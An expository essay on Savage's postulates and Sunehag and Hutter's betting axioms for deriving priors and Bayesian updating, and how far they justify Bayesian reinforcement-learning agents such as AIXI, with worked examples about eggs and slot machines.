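# Bayesian rationality axioms and agents that learn by acting

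## What the axioms claim, and what it means to learn by acting

Bayesian decision theory is a formal account of how to choose under uncertainty. A person or machine that follows it assigns a probability to each way the world might be, updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and takes the option with the highest expected payoff. Its best-known defence rests on theorems that start from axioms about choice that seem sensible, such as never turning down a sure profit. The theorems show that anyone whose choices obey the axioms chooses as if they held a single probability distribution over everything that could happen.

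Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn from reward. The agent takes an action, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and acts again. Its designer wants to maximize the total reward, usually without knowing in advance how the world will respond. If the theorems cover this situation, the designer has a principled reason to build a Bayesian agent. It is not obvious that they do, because a reinforcement learner observes only the results of the actions it takes.

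### Preferences, bets and Bayes' rule

This literature defines preference by what someone does. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (a revised edition of his 1954 book), the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) takes preferring one act to another to mean, roughly, picking it when those two are the only acts on offer. He distrusted definitions that rely on introspection. *Utility* is a number for how much an outcome is worth to the chooser, on a scale that lets the chooser rank uncertain options by their average utility. In reinforcement learning, the reward plays this role.

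Savage's example is a cook making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the cook must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. Breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and ruins the other five if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first gives a six-egg omelet if it is good and a five-egg omelet if it is rotten, but leaves a saucer to wash. Throwing it away gives a five-egg omelet and wastes the egg if it is good. On this view, an act is a table that pairs each state of the world with a consequence.

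An act whose consequences are numbers is a *bet*, or contract. It lists a payoff for each possible outcome, and an agent accepts or rejects it. A bet on the egg might pay 1 if it is good and −5 if it is rotten. An agent's *prior* is its probability distribution before it observes anything. A cook whose prior probability of a rotten egg is 0.1 expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from this bet, and accepts it.

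Now the cook puts the egg in water and it floats. The *posterior* is the distribution she holds after conditioning the prior on what she has observed, and Bayes' rule gives it. Suppose that nine rotten eggs in ten float, and one good egg in ten:

P(rotten | floats) = P(floats | rotten) × P(rotten) / P(floats)
= (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

The same bet now has an expected payoff of 0.5 − 2.5 = −2, and she should turn it down.

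### Environments, policies and value

Describing an agent that acts repeatedly requires more terms. The definitions here follow *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015). The *history* is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward, given the history and the agent's action. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every history. Because these probabilities can depend on the whole history, an early mistake may permanently remove some of the agent's options.

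The *value* of a policy π in an environment ν is the expected discounted sum of rewards. From a history h that ends just before step t,

V(π, ν, h) = E[ r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + … ]

where r_t is the reward at step t. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. With γ = 0.99999, as Sunehag and Hutter point out, the agent in effect looks 100,000 steps ahead, far further than any practical planner can search in a complex domain.

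The agent does not know which environment it is in, so a Bayesian designer lists candidate environments and gives each a positive weight, with the weights summing to one. The weighted average of the candidates is a *mixture*, usually written ξ, which is itself an environment and serves as the agent's single prior. At the start, the value of a policy in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the candidates, and the Bayesian agent adopts the policy with the highest average. As the history grows, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the candidates that gave higher probability to the observations the agent has received.

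### Partial feedback

A weather forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain tomorrow will later see whether it rains. Her forecast does not affect the weather, so she can use the outcome to score every forecast she might have made. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, uses weather forecasting as his example of a problem in which the agent cannot influence the environment.

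A gambler in front of a row of slot machines is worse off, because she sees only the payout of the machine she plays. An agent that sees only the result of the action it took has *partial feedback*. Sunehag and Hutter note that if an agent sees the outcome of a bet only when it accepts the bet, then it can learn about the world only by accepting bets. The omelet example has a little of this too, since the cook can learn whether the egg is good by using the saucer, which then needs washing, but never finds out if he throws the egg away.

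Partial feedback creates a tension between *exploitation*, which means taking the action that looks best on present beliefs, and *exploration*, which means taking an action for what it may reveal. Suppose the gambler can play two machines. She knows that the first pays 0.6 on every pull. The second pays either 1 on every pull or nothing on every pull, and her prior gives each possibility a probability of one half. With one pull left, the second machine has an expected payout of 0.5, so she plays the first. With two pulls left, playing the first machine twice pays 1.2. If she tries the second machine first, there is a one-half chance that it pays 1, in which case she plays it again and ends with 2. Otherwise it pays nothing, and she switches to the first machine and ends with 0.6. The expected total is 1.3, so she should try the second machine first.

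So a Bayesian agent can explore without being separately instructed to. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes exploration this way in AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which maximises expected reward under a mixture of all computable environments. An action that is likely to reduce useful uncertainty already has a high expected reward, and AIXI stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain. How much it explores depends on the prior and the discount factor γ. If the gambler plays forever, trying the second machine is worth (0.5 + 0.3γ)/(1 − γ) and staying with the first is worth 0.6/(1 − γ), so she tries the second only if γ is above one third. If γ is lower, she never learns whether the second machine always pays.

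The forecaster and the gambler also differ mathematically. Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of algorithmic probability, studied a forecaster who mixes all computable hypotheses to predict data from any computable process. He proved that the squared gaps between her probabilities and the true ones, added up over all time, have a finite expected total, so the gaps must shrink to zero. Hutter extended the bound to an agent that acts, but acknowledged that he could guarantee convergence only along the actions and observations that actually occur. An agent choosing between policies also needs accurate predictions about the alternatives.

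### The argument in four claims

The case for building a reinforcement learner on Bayesian lines runs through four claims, which are easy to blur together:

1. An agent with consistent preferences among bets acts as if it held one prior.
2. An agent that stays consistent over time revises that prior by Bayes' rule.
3. Both results extend from single bets to whole policies.
4. An agent built this way learns to act well.

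Sunehag and Hutter offer their axioms as a proof of the first three claims, but not of the fourth, which needs assumptions about the world and about the prior. *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) does prove a theorem about learning to act well, but it assumes that the agent gives positive weight to every environment in the class. It also assumes that there is a sequence of policies that approaches the best attainable reward in whichever of those environments is the true one. The paper therefore assumes that the class is learnable and shows that a Bayesian agent then learns it, which is a much weaker result than the version of claim 4 a designer would want.

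Sunehag and Hutter state more bluntly in their later paper that no agent can guarantee good outcomes in general reinforcement learning. Hutter was more hopeful in 2000, when his stated main claim was that AIXI would be optimal in any computable environment, but he argued for this by analogy with forecasting and wrote that he expected it. Later work found priors for which the claim fails, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites a "dogmatic" one under which AIXI never converges to acting optimally.

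No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under AIXI's own prior, but Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI need not get the highest reward in each individual environment. Any Bayesian agent does best according to its own prior by construction, and its reward in the true environment may be much lower than it expects.

### Where the argument comes from

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti arrived independently, in the 1920s and 1930s, at the idea that someone's probabilities are the odds at which they would bet. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, approached from the other side. They took the probabilities as given and asked what follows from orderly preferences. They used four axioms:

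- completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent
- transitivity: if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C
- independence: mixing A and B with the same third option in the same proportion does not reverse the preference between them
- continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B

From these they derived the existence of utilities, such that the agent's preferences amount to maximising expected utility.

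In 1954 Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from seven postulates about preferences among acts, without assuming either. He credited his view of probability mainly to de Finetti and the modern theory of utility to von Neumann and Morgenstern. He hoped to show that personal probability could justify the working methods of his fellow statisticians, most of whom understood probability as long-run frequency. In the 1972 preface to his book, he admitted that he had not found that justification for one method after another, but he did not withdraw the theory of choice in the book's first half. Economists adopted that theory as a description of how people behave, but it has not described behavior well. Sunehag and Hutter think it is better suited to be a normative theory or a design principle for artificial intelligence.

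Hutter took a different approach in 2000 to define AIXI, an agent that cannot be computed exactly. Decision theory specifies what an agent should do if it knows the true environment. Solomonoff's theory covers prediction from an unknown source of data, provided that the forecaster cannot influence the source. Hutter combined the two by replacing the unknown true environment with a mixture over all programs that could generate the agent's observations. A program of length ℓ has weight 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs get more weight.

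Sunehag and Hutter then linked reinforcement learning back to the axioms. A reinforcement learner receives its rewards from outside, so its utility is given and only the probabilities have to be derived. This reverses the problem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, who took probabilities as given and derived utility. Sunehag and Hutter's 2011 paper derives the probabilities from axioms about accepting and rejecting bets. Their 2015 paper shows that the strict version of the axioms leads to agents of AIXI's general form, with one mixture as the prior, and introduces a looser version that allows a set of priors.

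### What "rational" means here

Throughout this literature, "rational" means internally consistent. Savage compared his postulates to the rules of logic and said he would mainly use them "to police my own decisions for consistency". He did not think he could refute someone who understood the postulates and preferred to break them. He could only report that when he caught himself preferring act A to B, B to C and C to A, he felt as uncomfortable as if he had contradicted himself, and found it easy to give up one of those preferences.

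An agent can be consistent and still have false beliefs. Savage expected two reasonable people with the same evidence to disagree about probabilities. A cook who is nearly certain that the egg is good violates no axiom, even if every egg in the kitchen is rotten. The agent also doesn't need to store probabilities explicitly. Sunehag and Hutter allow the decision maker to be a human, a dog, a computer or just a set of rules, as long as its choices are consistent, as if it had probabilities.

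The definition also doesn't require an agent to succeed, and methods in everyday use can fail to meet it. For example, ε-greedy, a common rule in reinforcement learning, takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random action with a small probability ε. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) points out that such algorithms count as irrational under Sunehag and Hutter's axioms. Yet MC-AIXI-CTW, a practical approximation to AIXI from 2011, was built to make random exploratory moves. According to Sunehag and Hutter, without such moves, an agent that plans only to the end of the current game, as that one did, would be likely to settle on a severely suboptimal policy.

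Savage himself added another restriction. He proposed treating a chain of decisions as a single choice of policy, made in advance, under the motto "look before you leap". But he conceded that applying this to a whole life would be "utterly ridiculous", and that people cannot even plan a picnic or play chess that way. He therefore proposed applying the theory to small, artificially isolated problems, though he had no general rule for picking them. *Making decisions in large worlds* accepts this restriction and argues that Bayesian decision theory is properly valid only where it is always feasible to look before one leaps. An agent that chooses a policy for every possible history is trying to plan its whole life in advance.

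## Deriving a single prior from preferences

There are two main derivations of the claim that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it held one prior. Savage derives utilities along with probabilities, while Sunehag and Hutter take rewards as given and need fewer and simpler axioms. The mathematics is mostly uncontroversial, but researchers dispute whether the axioms are reasonable demands and whether an agent that learns by acting could meet them.

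### Savage's postulates

In Savage's theory, a *state* is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant to the decision. A dozen eggs, each either good or rotten, have 2¹² = 4,096 states. An *event* is a set of states, so "exactly one egg is rotten" is an event with 12 states. An *act* is a function from states to consequences.

Every such function counts as an act, whether or not anyone could perform it. The omelet problem has two states and six different consequences, so it has 6² = 36 acts, and the cook can perform three of them. One of the other 33 destroys five good eggs if the sixth egg is good and produces a six-egg omelet if it is rotten. The cook must have a place for that act in his ranking too. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, thinks this assumption important enough to list as a postulate of its own, ahead of the seven that Savage numbered.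 In plain words, the seven are:

- P1: the person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
- P2, the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same consequences outside some event, the preference between them depends only on their consequences inside it.
- P3: learning that an event has happened does not change which of two consequences the person prefers.
- P4: someone who would rather stake a prize on event A than on event B would do so whatever the prize.
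- P5: the person is not indifferent between all acts.
- P6: if the person prefers one act to another, it is possible to divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing either act's consequence on any one of them would not overturn the preference.
- P7: an act that is at least as good as getting any one of another act's possible consequences for certain is at least as good as that other act. The same holds with "bad" in place of "good".

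P2 has attracted the most argument. Savage introduces it with the example of a businessman who is considering buying a property and believes the next presidential election affects its value. The businessman decides he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win. He should therefore buy now, without knowing who will win. Savage writes that, apart perhaps from P1, he knows of no other principle of decision outside logic that people accept so readily.

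The French economist Maurice Allais devised a choice in which many people break it. Bradley gives a version with a hundred numbered tickets, one of which somebody draws at random:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–10 | Tickets 11–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act f | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Act g | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Act f′ | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Act g′ | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

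On the first ten tickets, f pays the same as f′, and g pays the same as g′. On the other ninety, f pays the same as g, and f′ pays the same as g′. P2 therefore requires anyone who chooses f over g to choose f′ over g′ as well. Many people instead choose f over g and g′ over f′, and many stick to their answers even after someone shows them the conflict.

Bradley considers the defence that the table omits regret, which is also a consequence for someone who ends up with nothing after turning down a certain million. He admits that this makes the theory hard to test, because an observer can explain away any violation by adding a feeling to the table. A reinforcement learner does not need this defence, because its reward already covers everything that counts. So if it chose f and g′ with these sums as its rewards, no probabilities could make both choices maximise expected reward.

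P3 causes a different problem. A person on the way to a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket and prefers the suit, but would prefer the racket after learning that there is no water nearby. Savage replies that the consequences are things like a swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim, rather than owning a racket. A consequence has to include everything the person cares about, so that no further news can change what it is worth to them.

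This reply conflicts with the rule that every function is an act. Bradley's example is someone who prefers £100 to a case of wine, except when inflation is high. If the consequence becomes "£100 when inflation is low", the theory requires an act that delivers that consequence even when inflation is high. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this kind of objection in a letter to Savage in 1971. Savage answered that such acts serve as "something like construction lines in geometry" and need not be available. Bradley is not persuaded, and it is hard to see how anyone could have a considered preference about a self-contradictory act.

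### From preference to probability and utility

The proof first defines "more probable" through choice. The cook considers event A more probable than event B if he would rather bet on A than on B for the same prize. P4 ensures that this ranking does not depend on the prize, and P1 ensures that he can compare any two events. P2 makes the ranking consistent with adding probabilities. If C cannot happen together with either A or B, he considers "A or C" more probable than "B or C" exactly when he considers A more probable than B, because both bets give the same prize if C happens.

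Comparing events with a set of equally probable outcomes turns this ranking into numbers. Suppose the cook regards all 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses as equally probable. He would rather bet on a rotten egg than on any 102 of the sequences, but would rather bet on any 103 of them than on a rotten egg. His probability for a rotten egg then lies between 102/1,024 and 103/1,024, or between 0.0996 and 0.1006. Longer runs of tosses narrow this range until only one number fits. P6 guarantees that the states can serve in place of the coin tosses, because it allows the person to divide them as finely as the measurement requires.

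This derivation requires infinitely many states, so it does not cover the two-state omelet problem unless the cook adds something like the coin. *The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision Making* reaches a similar result for any number of states by letting the person use a fifty-fifty randomisation to choose between two acts.

The last step is to derive utilities. Once every event has a probability, an act with finitely many consequences amounts to a lottery. Breaking the egg into the bowl, for example, gives a 0.9 chance of a six-egg omelet and a 0.1 chance of losing all the eggs. Savage showed that preferences over these lotteries obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Their theorem then supplies utilities such that the person prefers one act to another exactly when it has the higher expected utility. P7 extends this result to acts with infinitely many possible consequences.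 Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020) quote Savage's explanation that he made P6 slightly stronger than he needed to derive probabilities alone, because the utility step concerns acts in general.

The theorem delivers a unique probability distribution, but Bradley points out that it is unique only if a consequence has the same utility in every state. The cook's earlier bet, which pays 1 if the egg is good and −5 if it is rotten, is worth 0.4 to him at a prior of 0.9 for a good egg. An observer could instead suppose that he gives each state a probability of 0.5, and that payoffs count 1.8 times over when the egg is good and 0.2 times over when it is rotten:

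0.5 × 1.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × (−5) = 0.4

The two descriptions agree on every bet, so we cannot tell from his choices which is right. Reinforcement learning has an advantage here because it starts from rewards. The designer settles the question in advance, since a reward of 1 counts the same wherever the agent receives it.

Savage's states also do not depend on the act. The egg is already good or rotten, and breaking it into a saucer doesn't change that. As Bradley observes, the theorem therefore gives no probabilities for anything the person's choice can influence. This excludes most of what a reinforcement learner needs to predict. Extending the argument to actions that change the outcome is a separate step.

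### The four betting axioms

Sunehag and Hutter consider an agent that is about to see one of m possible outcomes. Someone offers it a bet x = (x₁, …, x_m), where x_i is the reward it receives if outcome i occurs. All that matters about the agent is which bets it accepts and which it rejects. It can do both with the same bet, which means that either decision would suit it. The agent is strictly rational if it satisfies four axioms:

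1. Completeness: it accepts or rejects every possible bet.
2. Symmetry: it accepts x exactly when it rejects −x, which is the same bet taken from the other side.
3. Convexity of accepting: if it accepts x and y, it accepts λx + γy for all positive numbers λ and γ.
4. Accepting sure profits: if every payoff in x is positive, it accepts x and does not reject it.

They prove that, under these conditions, there is exactly one set of probabilities p₁, …, p_m such that the agent accepts every bet for which Σ p_i x_i is positive and none for which it is negative.

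These axioms concern one bet at a time, but they also cover choices between options, because an agent that must choose between x and y prefers x if it would accept the bet x − y. Such a bet can have negative payoffs even when all rewards are positive. Transitivity follows from the third axiom, since (x − y) + (y − z) = x − z. The sure-thing principle (P2) also follows, because the difference between two options is zero wherever they pay the same, so those cases don't affect the choice. Anyone who rejects P2 must therefore also reject some part of this framework.

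### Why the accepted bets fill half the space

The proof is geometric. A bet with m payoffs is a point in m-dimensional space, and the aim is to show that a flat boundary through the origin separates the accepted bets from the rejected ones. The steps below follow Sunehag and Hutter, with the details filled in:

1. By convexity, the accepted bets form a convex cone. If two bets are in it, so are their sum and every positive multiple of either. By symmetry, the rejected bets are the mirror image of this cone.
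2. The cone is not the whole space. If the agent accepted the bet that loses 1 in every outcome, then by symmetry it would reject the bet that wins 1 in every outcome, and the fourth axiom forbids that.
3. The interiors of the two cones do not overlap. Suppose that a bet x lay inside both. By symmetry, −x would lie inside both too. Adding x to −x, with a little room around each, would put a small ball around the origin inside the accepted cone. Scaling up the ball would fill the whole space, which step 2 rules out.
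4. Two convex regions whose interiors do not overlap have a flat surface between them. This is the separating hyperplane theorem, a geometric form of the Hahn–Banach theorem. The surface passes through the origin because the zero bet is its own mirror image, so the agent both accepts and rejects it.
5. By completeness, every bet belongs to one cone or the other. No gap remains between them, and each cone fills everything on its own side of the surface.
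6. Let p be the vector at right angles to the surface, pointing to the accepted side. Accepted bets then have Σ p_i x_i ≥ 0. None of the p_i can be negative. If p₁ were, a bet with a huge payoff on outcome 1 and tiny positive payoffs elsewhere would fall on the rejected side, although it is a sure profit. Dividing p by the sum of its entries turns it into a probability distribution.

The prior is therefore the direction the boundary faces. The axioms require the boundary to be flat, but they restrict its direction only as described in step 6.

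### A case with two outcomes

For the egg, a bet is a pair of payoffs, the first if the egg is good and the second if it is rotten. A cook with a prior of 0.9 that the egg is good accepts a bet when 0.9 × (payoff if good) + 0.1 × (payoff if rotten) is positive. The straight line through the origin and (1, −9) separates the bets he accepts from those he rejects, and his prior, drawn as the arrow (0.9, 0.1), is perpendicular to it.

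An observer can work backwards from the cook's choices to his prior. She offers him bets of the form (1, −k), which gain him 1 if the egg is good and lose him k if it is rotten, and raises k until he stops accepting. He stops at k = 9, so he must think the egg is nine times as likely to be good as rotten. She then offers the reverse bets, (−1, k), and he should start accepting at k = 9 as well. If the two switching points differ, the boundary of the set of bets he accepts has a bend at the origin.

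Suppose the cook is cautious. He accepts (1, −k) only up to k = 5, and (−1, k) only from k = 12. The bets he accepts now fill a wedge smaller than half the plane. He refuses both (1, −9) and its mirror image (−1, 9), which breaks symmetry. If he says he has no verdict on either bet, he breaks completeness instead. He still satisfies convexity and takes every sure profit.

His caution can make him miss a sure gain when bets are offered separately. He turns down (1.1, −8.8), which is a scaled-up version of (1, −8), and he turns down (−1, 10). Together the two bets would have paid 0.1 if the egg was good and 1.2 if it was rotten. But he never accepts a sure loss, and he would take both bets if they were offered together. Symmetry therefore has weaker support than the rule against sure losses, and it needs a separate argument.

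An eager cook has the opposite bend. She accepts (1, −k) up to k = 12 and (−1, k) from k = 5, so she takes both (1, −10) and (−1, 6). One unit of the first and 1.2 units of the second add up to (−0.2, −2.8), a loss whatever the egg is like. Refusing this combination breaks convexity, and accepting it conflicts with symmetry and the fourth axiom. An optimistic agent has the same bend. Sunehag and Hutter later allow this by weakening symmetry, so that an agent may accept both sides of a bet but not reject both, and by requiring convexity of the rejected bets instead of the accepted ones.

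The boundary might also curve for larger bets. Many people would accept (1, −5) in pounds and refuse (1,000, −5,000). This breaks convexity, which requires the agent to accept every multiple of a bet it accepts. Sunehag and Hutter justify the requirement by saying that a multiple is just more of the same contract. That is reasonable for rewards but often wrong for money, because losing £5,000 may be far more than a thousand times as bad as losing £5. A designer who uses money or points as the reward should check that twice the number is worth twice as much.

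### Infinitely many outcomes

An agent such as AIXI weighs infinitely many candidate environments, so its bets are infinite lists of payoffs. The kind of prior the axioms produce depends on which lists count as bets.

A probability distribution is *finitely additive* if the probability that one of two mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. It is *countably additive* if this also holds for infinite sequences of such events. A distribution with only finite additivity can give each whole number a probability of zero but the set of all whole numbers a probability of one. A mixture needs countable additivity because it is a list of environments whose weights sum to one. If every environment had a weight of zero, Bayes' rule would have no weight to redistribute.

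Suppose the only bets are ones that *vanish at infinity*, meaning their payoffs approach zero further down the list. Replacing every payoff after the first j with zero changes no payoff by much if j is large, so the shortened bet is close to the original. If the agent's valuation is continuous, the values of the shortened bets approach the value of the whole bet. Each shortened bet is worth p₁x₁ + … + p_jx_j, so the whole bet is worth the infinite sum, with no extra term for the far end of the list. Continuity also keeps the total of the p_i finite. A bet that pays 1 on the first n outcomes never pays more than 1, so its value, p₁ + … + p_n, stays below a fixed limit however large n is. Sunehag and Hutter conclude that the prior is countably additive.

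For bets that vanish at infinity, continuity is an extra assumption. With finitely many outcomes, the bet that pays 1 in every case is still a sure profit after a small change to each payoff, so the accepted cone has an interior and step 4 of the proof works. But an arbitrarily small change can make any bet that vanishes at infinity lose in some cases, because its payoffs eventually become smaller than any fixed change. For example, an agent could weight all the outcomes equally and accept a bet whenever the payoffs add up to zero or more. This rule satisfies all four axioms for bets with finitely many non-zero payoffs, and a standard construction, an ultrafilter, extends it to the other vanishing bets. Yet equal weights on infinitely many outcomes cannot sum to one. Continuity excludes such agents by requiring that a small enough change in the payoffs never overturns a firm acceptance.

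If every bounded list counts as a bet, the axioms guarantee only finite additivity. The bet that pays 1 on every outcome is never close to its shortened versions, which pay nothing from some point on, so the agent can value the far end of the list separately. Sunehag and Hutter give the example of an agent that judges a bet by its long-run average payoff. This agent assigns probability zero to each individual outcome, and it would accept a bet that loses 1,000 on each of the first million outcomes and wins 0.01 on all the rest. It also needs a rule for breaking ties, because otherwise it would be willing to reject the sure profit 1, ½, ⅓, …, whose long-run average is zero.

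Savage's postulates also produce a probability distribution that is only finitely additive, as Gaifman and Liu (2017) note in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*. Kenneth Arrow later showed that adding an assumption of monotone continuity makes the distribution countably additive.

Sunehag and Hutter close this gap with a condition they call monotonicity, which requires the agent's decision on a bet to match its decision on the shortened versions once these are long enough. This excludes the agent that looks at long-run averages, because every shortened bet has an average of zero. Read literally, the condition also excludes ordinary expected-value maximisers, because a bet worth exactly zero can have shortened versions whose values alternate between slightly positive and slightly negative, however long they are. Sunehag and Hutter also state a safer version, in which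 the values of the shortened bets must approach the value of the whole bet. Under that version, the value of every bounded bet is Σ p_i x_i and the prior is countably additive.

Allowing even more bets, including some whose payoffs grow without limit, can also restore countable additivity. Sunehag and Hutter show that this works if the prior probabilities fall fast enough down the list to offset the growing payoffs.

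Reinforcement learning falls under the bounded case. With rewards between 0 and 1, the value of a policy never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), but it need not shrink as the list of environments goes on. Deriving a mixture over infinitely many environments therefore requires a continuity condition of this kind as well as the four axioms.

### A verdict on every conceivable bet

The theorem requires completeness, meaning that the agent must have a preference about every bet, including those it never receives. Sunehag and Hutter regard completeness as a description of the setting more than an assumption, since an agent that is offered a bet must take it or leave it, but this reasoning covers only the bets the agent receives.

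A cook who only ever faces the bet (1, −5), and accepts it, shows that he thinks the egg is at least five-sixths likely to be good, but any prior in that range explains his behaviour equally well. Sunehag and Hutter concede the same about an agent with a single task. Someone choosing between two pizza companies that charge the same for equally good pizzas needs only to believe that one is more often on time, without putting a number on that belief.

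In this account, a bet corresponds to the reward structure of a task. For example, a cleaning robot might gain reward for collecting dust and lose it for falling down the stairs. Completeness then means being ready for every possible task. This is a sensible requirement for a general-purpose agent that will receive new goals over the same set of outcomes. It is much harder to justify for a reinforcement learner with one fixed reward function, so the argument that such an agent must have a single prior is far weaker.

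Bradley separates the axioms that express requirements of reason from those that are there to make the proof work. He puts completeness in the second group, since nobody is irrational merely for lacking an opinion. Savage was somewhat tempted to allow acts that a person cannot compare, because people do experience indecision that is different from indifference. He guessed that the idea would prove a "blind alley", but added that only an enthusiastic exploration could settle it. He also acknowledged that his theory is demanding, because a person who fully satisfied it could not be uncertain about any mathematical question that logic can decide, such as the ten-thousandth digit of π.

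A more specific difficulty is that an agent that learns by acting may never learn which state was true. *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) distinguishes between problems that come with natural states and problems whose states a theorist has to construct. A cook's egg has natural states, because it is either good or rotten and the cook can find out which. The states have to be constructed for a gambler who has one pull and two slot machines, each of which would pay either 1 or nothing. To be independent of her choice, each state has to specify what both machines would pay, which gives four states. She sees the payout of only one machine, so she never learns which of the four was true.

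She has only two options, but there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign a payoff of 1 or nothing to the four states, and completeness requires her to rank them all. One of these acts pays 1 exactly when the two machines would have given different results, a bet that nobody who can pull only one machine could ever settle. Gilboa and colleagues reach the same count with bets on two urns, and make the same point about a president deciding whether to go to war, who will never learn what the other decision would have brought. They accept that complete preferences may be reasonable over a small set of natural states, but consider them far more demanding over a constructed set. A reinforcement learner with partial feedback faces the more demanding case at every step.

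### Choosing a prior without information

An agent that satisfies all the axioms has a prior, but the axioms do not help anyone choose which one. Gilboa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a public talk titled "Cydophines and Abordites". A Bayesian who has never met either word must still have a probability that all cydophines are abordites. She might try 50 per cent, because she has no reason to lean either way. But she could equally list four possibilities: cydophines are a kind of abordite, abordites are a kind of cydophine, the two never overlap, or they are logically independent. Treating those as equally likely gives a different answer. She can pick a number without being inconsistent, but Gilboa and colleagues still consider it irrational to pick one arbitrarily and insist that it is the probability.

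In another of their examples, with much higher stakes, a health official must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborn babies. It will prevent some deaths and may cause others, and nobody knows the probabilities. If some made-up probabilities favour the vaccine and others count against it, the decision depends on which ones the official makes up. Gilboa and colleagues think rational beliefs must fit the evidence as well as each other. Under Savage's axioms, someone can start with a zero probability that smoking is harmful and will then keep it at zero forever, a belief which they call irrational.

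They would give up either completeness or P2. Without completeness, the official can decline to rank the options and fall back on a default, such as common medical practice. Without P2, she can choose the option with the best worst case. They admit that neither approach is perfectly rational, since defaults favour the status quo for no good reason and P2 seems to them very plausible in itself. But they claim that inventing a prior is not perfectly rational either, so sometimes there is no perfectly rational way to decide.

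A Bayesian can answer that the official has to decide, because leaving the vaccine out is also a decision, and it too leads to deaths, even if it is called the default. If she weighs lives consistently, her decision will fit some range of probabilities, and it seems better to state them so that others can criticise them. *On rereading Savage* (2021) argues similarly that people bet on one-off events, such as Donald Trump's re-election in 2024, and so must have probabilities for them. The official does have to decide, but a single decision, like the cook's single bet, reveals only a range of probabilities. Narrowing that range to one number requires completeness, which is the axiom in dispute.

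Another Bayesian answer is to choose the prior by a rule. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) propose giving equal probability to the options at each step of a description. The prior then depends on the description, as their example shows. A box contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. If the description first separates fruit from vegetables, the carrot gets a probability of 1/2 and the apple and orange get 1/4 each. If it lists the three items, each gets 1/3. To address this, they describe things by programs for a universal computer, which can imitate any other computer. The resulting weights are at least a constant fraction of those from any other computable description.

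That limits the arbitrariness but doesn't remove it, because the constant can be very large and somebody still has to choose the computer. In their later paper, Sunehag and Hutter say that the problem of the arbitrary prior is only partly resolved and that the choice substantially influences the outcome.

The Bayesian can also reply that two people with different priors will usually come to agree if they see enough of the same data, provided that neither has ruled out what the other thinks possible. This is a good answer for a weather forecaster, whose data arrive whatever she predicts, but a poor one for the earlier gambler, who has one machine that always pays 0.6 and another that pays either 1 every time or nothing. If she can play forever and q is her prior probability that the uncertain machine is the good kind, she tries it only if q + 0.6γ(1 − q) is greater than 0.6. With γ = 0.3,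 q must be above about 0.512. Suppose two gamblers start at 0.52 and 0.50, and neither has any reason for her number. The first tries the machine at once and learns the truth, while the second never tries it and so never sees the evidence that would correct her.

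## Deriving the posterior: why and when to update by Bayes' rule

An agent's prior determines which bets it accepts now, including bets that depend on evidence it does not yet have, but not which bets it will accept once that evidence arrives. Showing that a consistent agent revises its prior by Bayes' rule therefore requires an argument that connects its present preferences to its later ones. The three main candidates all rest on conditions that an agent can break by acting.

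### Bets that lapse without the evidence

A *called-off bet* takes effect only if a stated piece of evidence arrives, and otherwise pays nothing. Suppose someone offers the cook a bet that pays 1 if the egg is good and −5 if it is rotten, but lapses unless the egg floats in water. As before, one egg in ten is rotten, and nine rotten eggs in ten float, against one good egg in ten. The chance that the egg is good and floats is then 0.09, and so is the chance that it is rotten and floats. The bet is worth

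0.09 × 1 − 0.09 × 5 = −0.36

and he turns it down. Dividing by 0.18, the probability that the egg floats, gives −2, which is what the ordinary bet was worth to him after he had seen the egg float. Dividing by a positive number cannot change the sign, so the decision is the same.

In *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter define conditional probability in this way. Let r_ij be the prior probability that outcome i occurs together with evidence j. A bet y on the outcome that lapses unless the evidence is j₀ is an ordinary bet on pairs, with a payoff of zero for every pair that does not contain j₀. The four betting axioms therefore already cover it, and the agent accepts it when Σ_i r_{i,j₀} y_i is positive. If j₀ has a positive probability, the agent decides as if it held

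P(i | j₀) = r_{i,j₀} / Σ_k r_{k,j₀}

which is Bayes' rule. As a rule about present bets, it needs no axiom beyond the original four.

Sunehag and Hutter then define the "informed" decision maker, the agent after it has seen part of a sequence, as one that uses these conditional probabilities. They define learning this way without arguing that an agent should learn like this. An agent could satisfy all four axioms with one prior on Monday and an unrelated prior on Tuesday.

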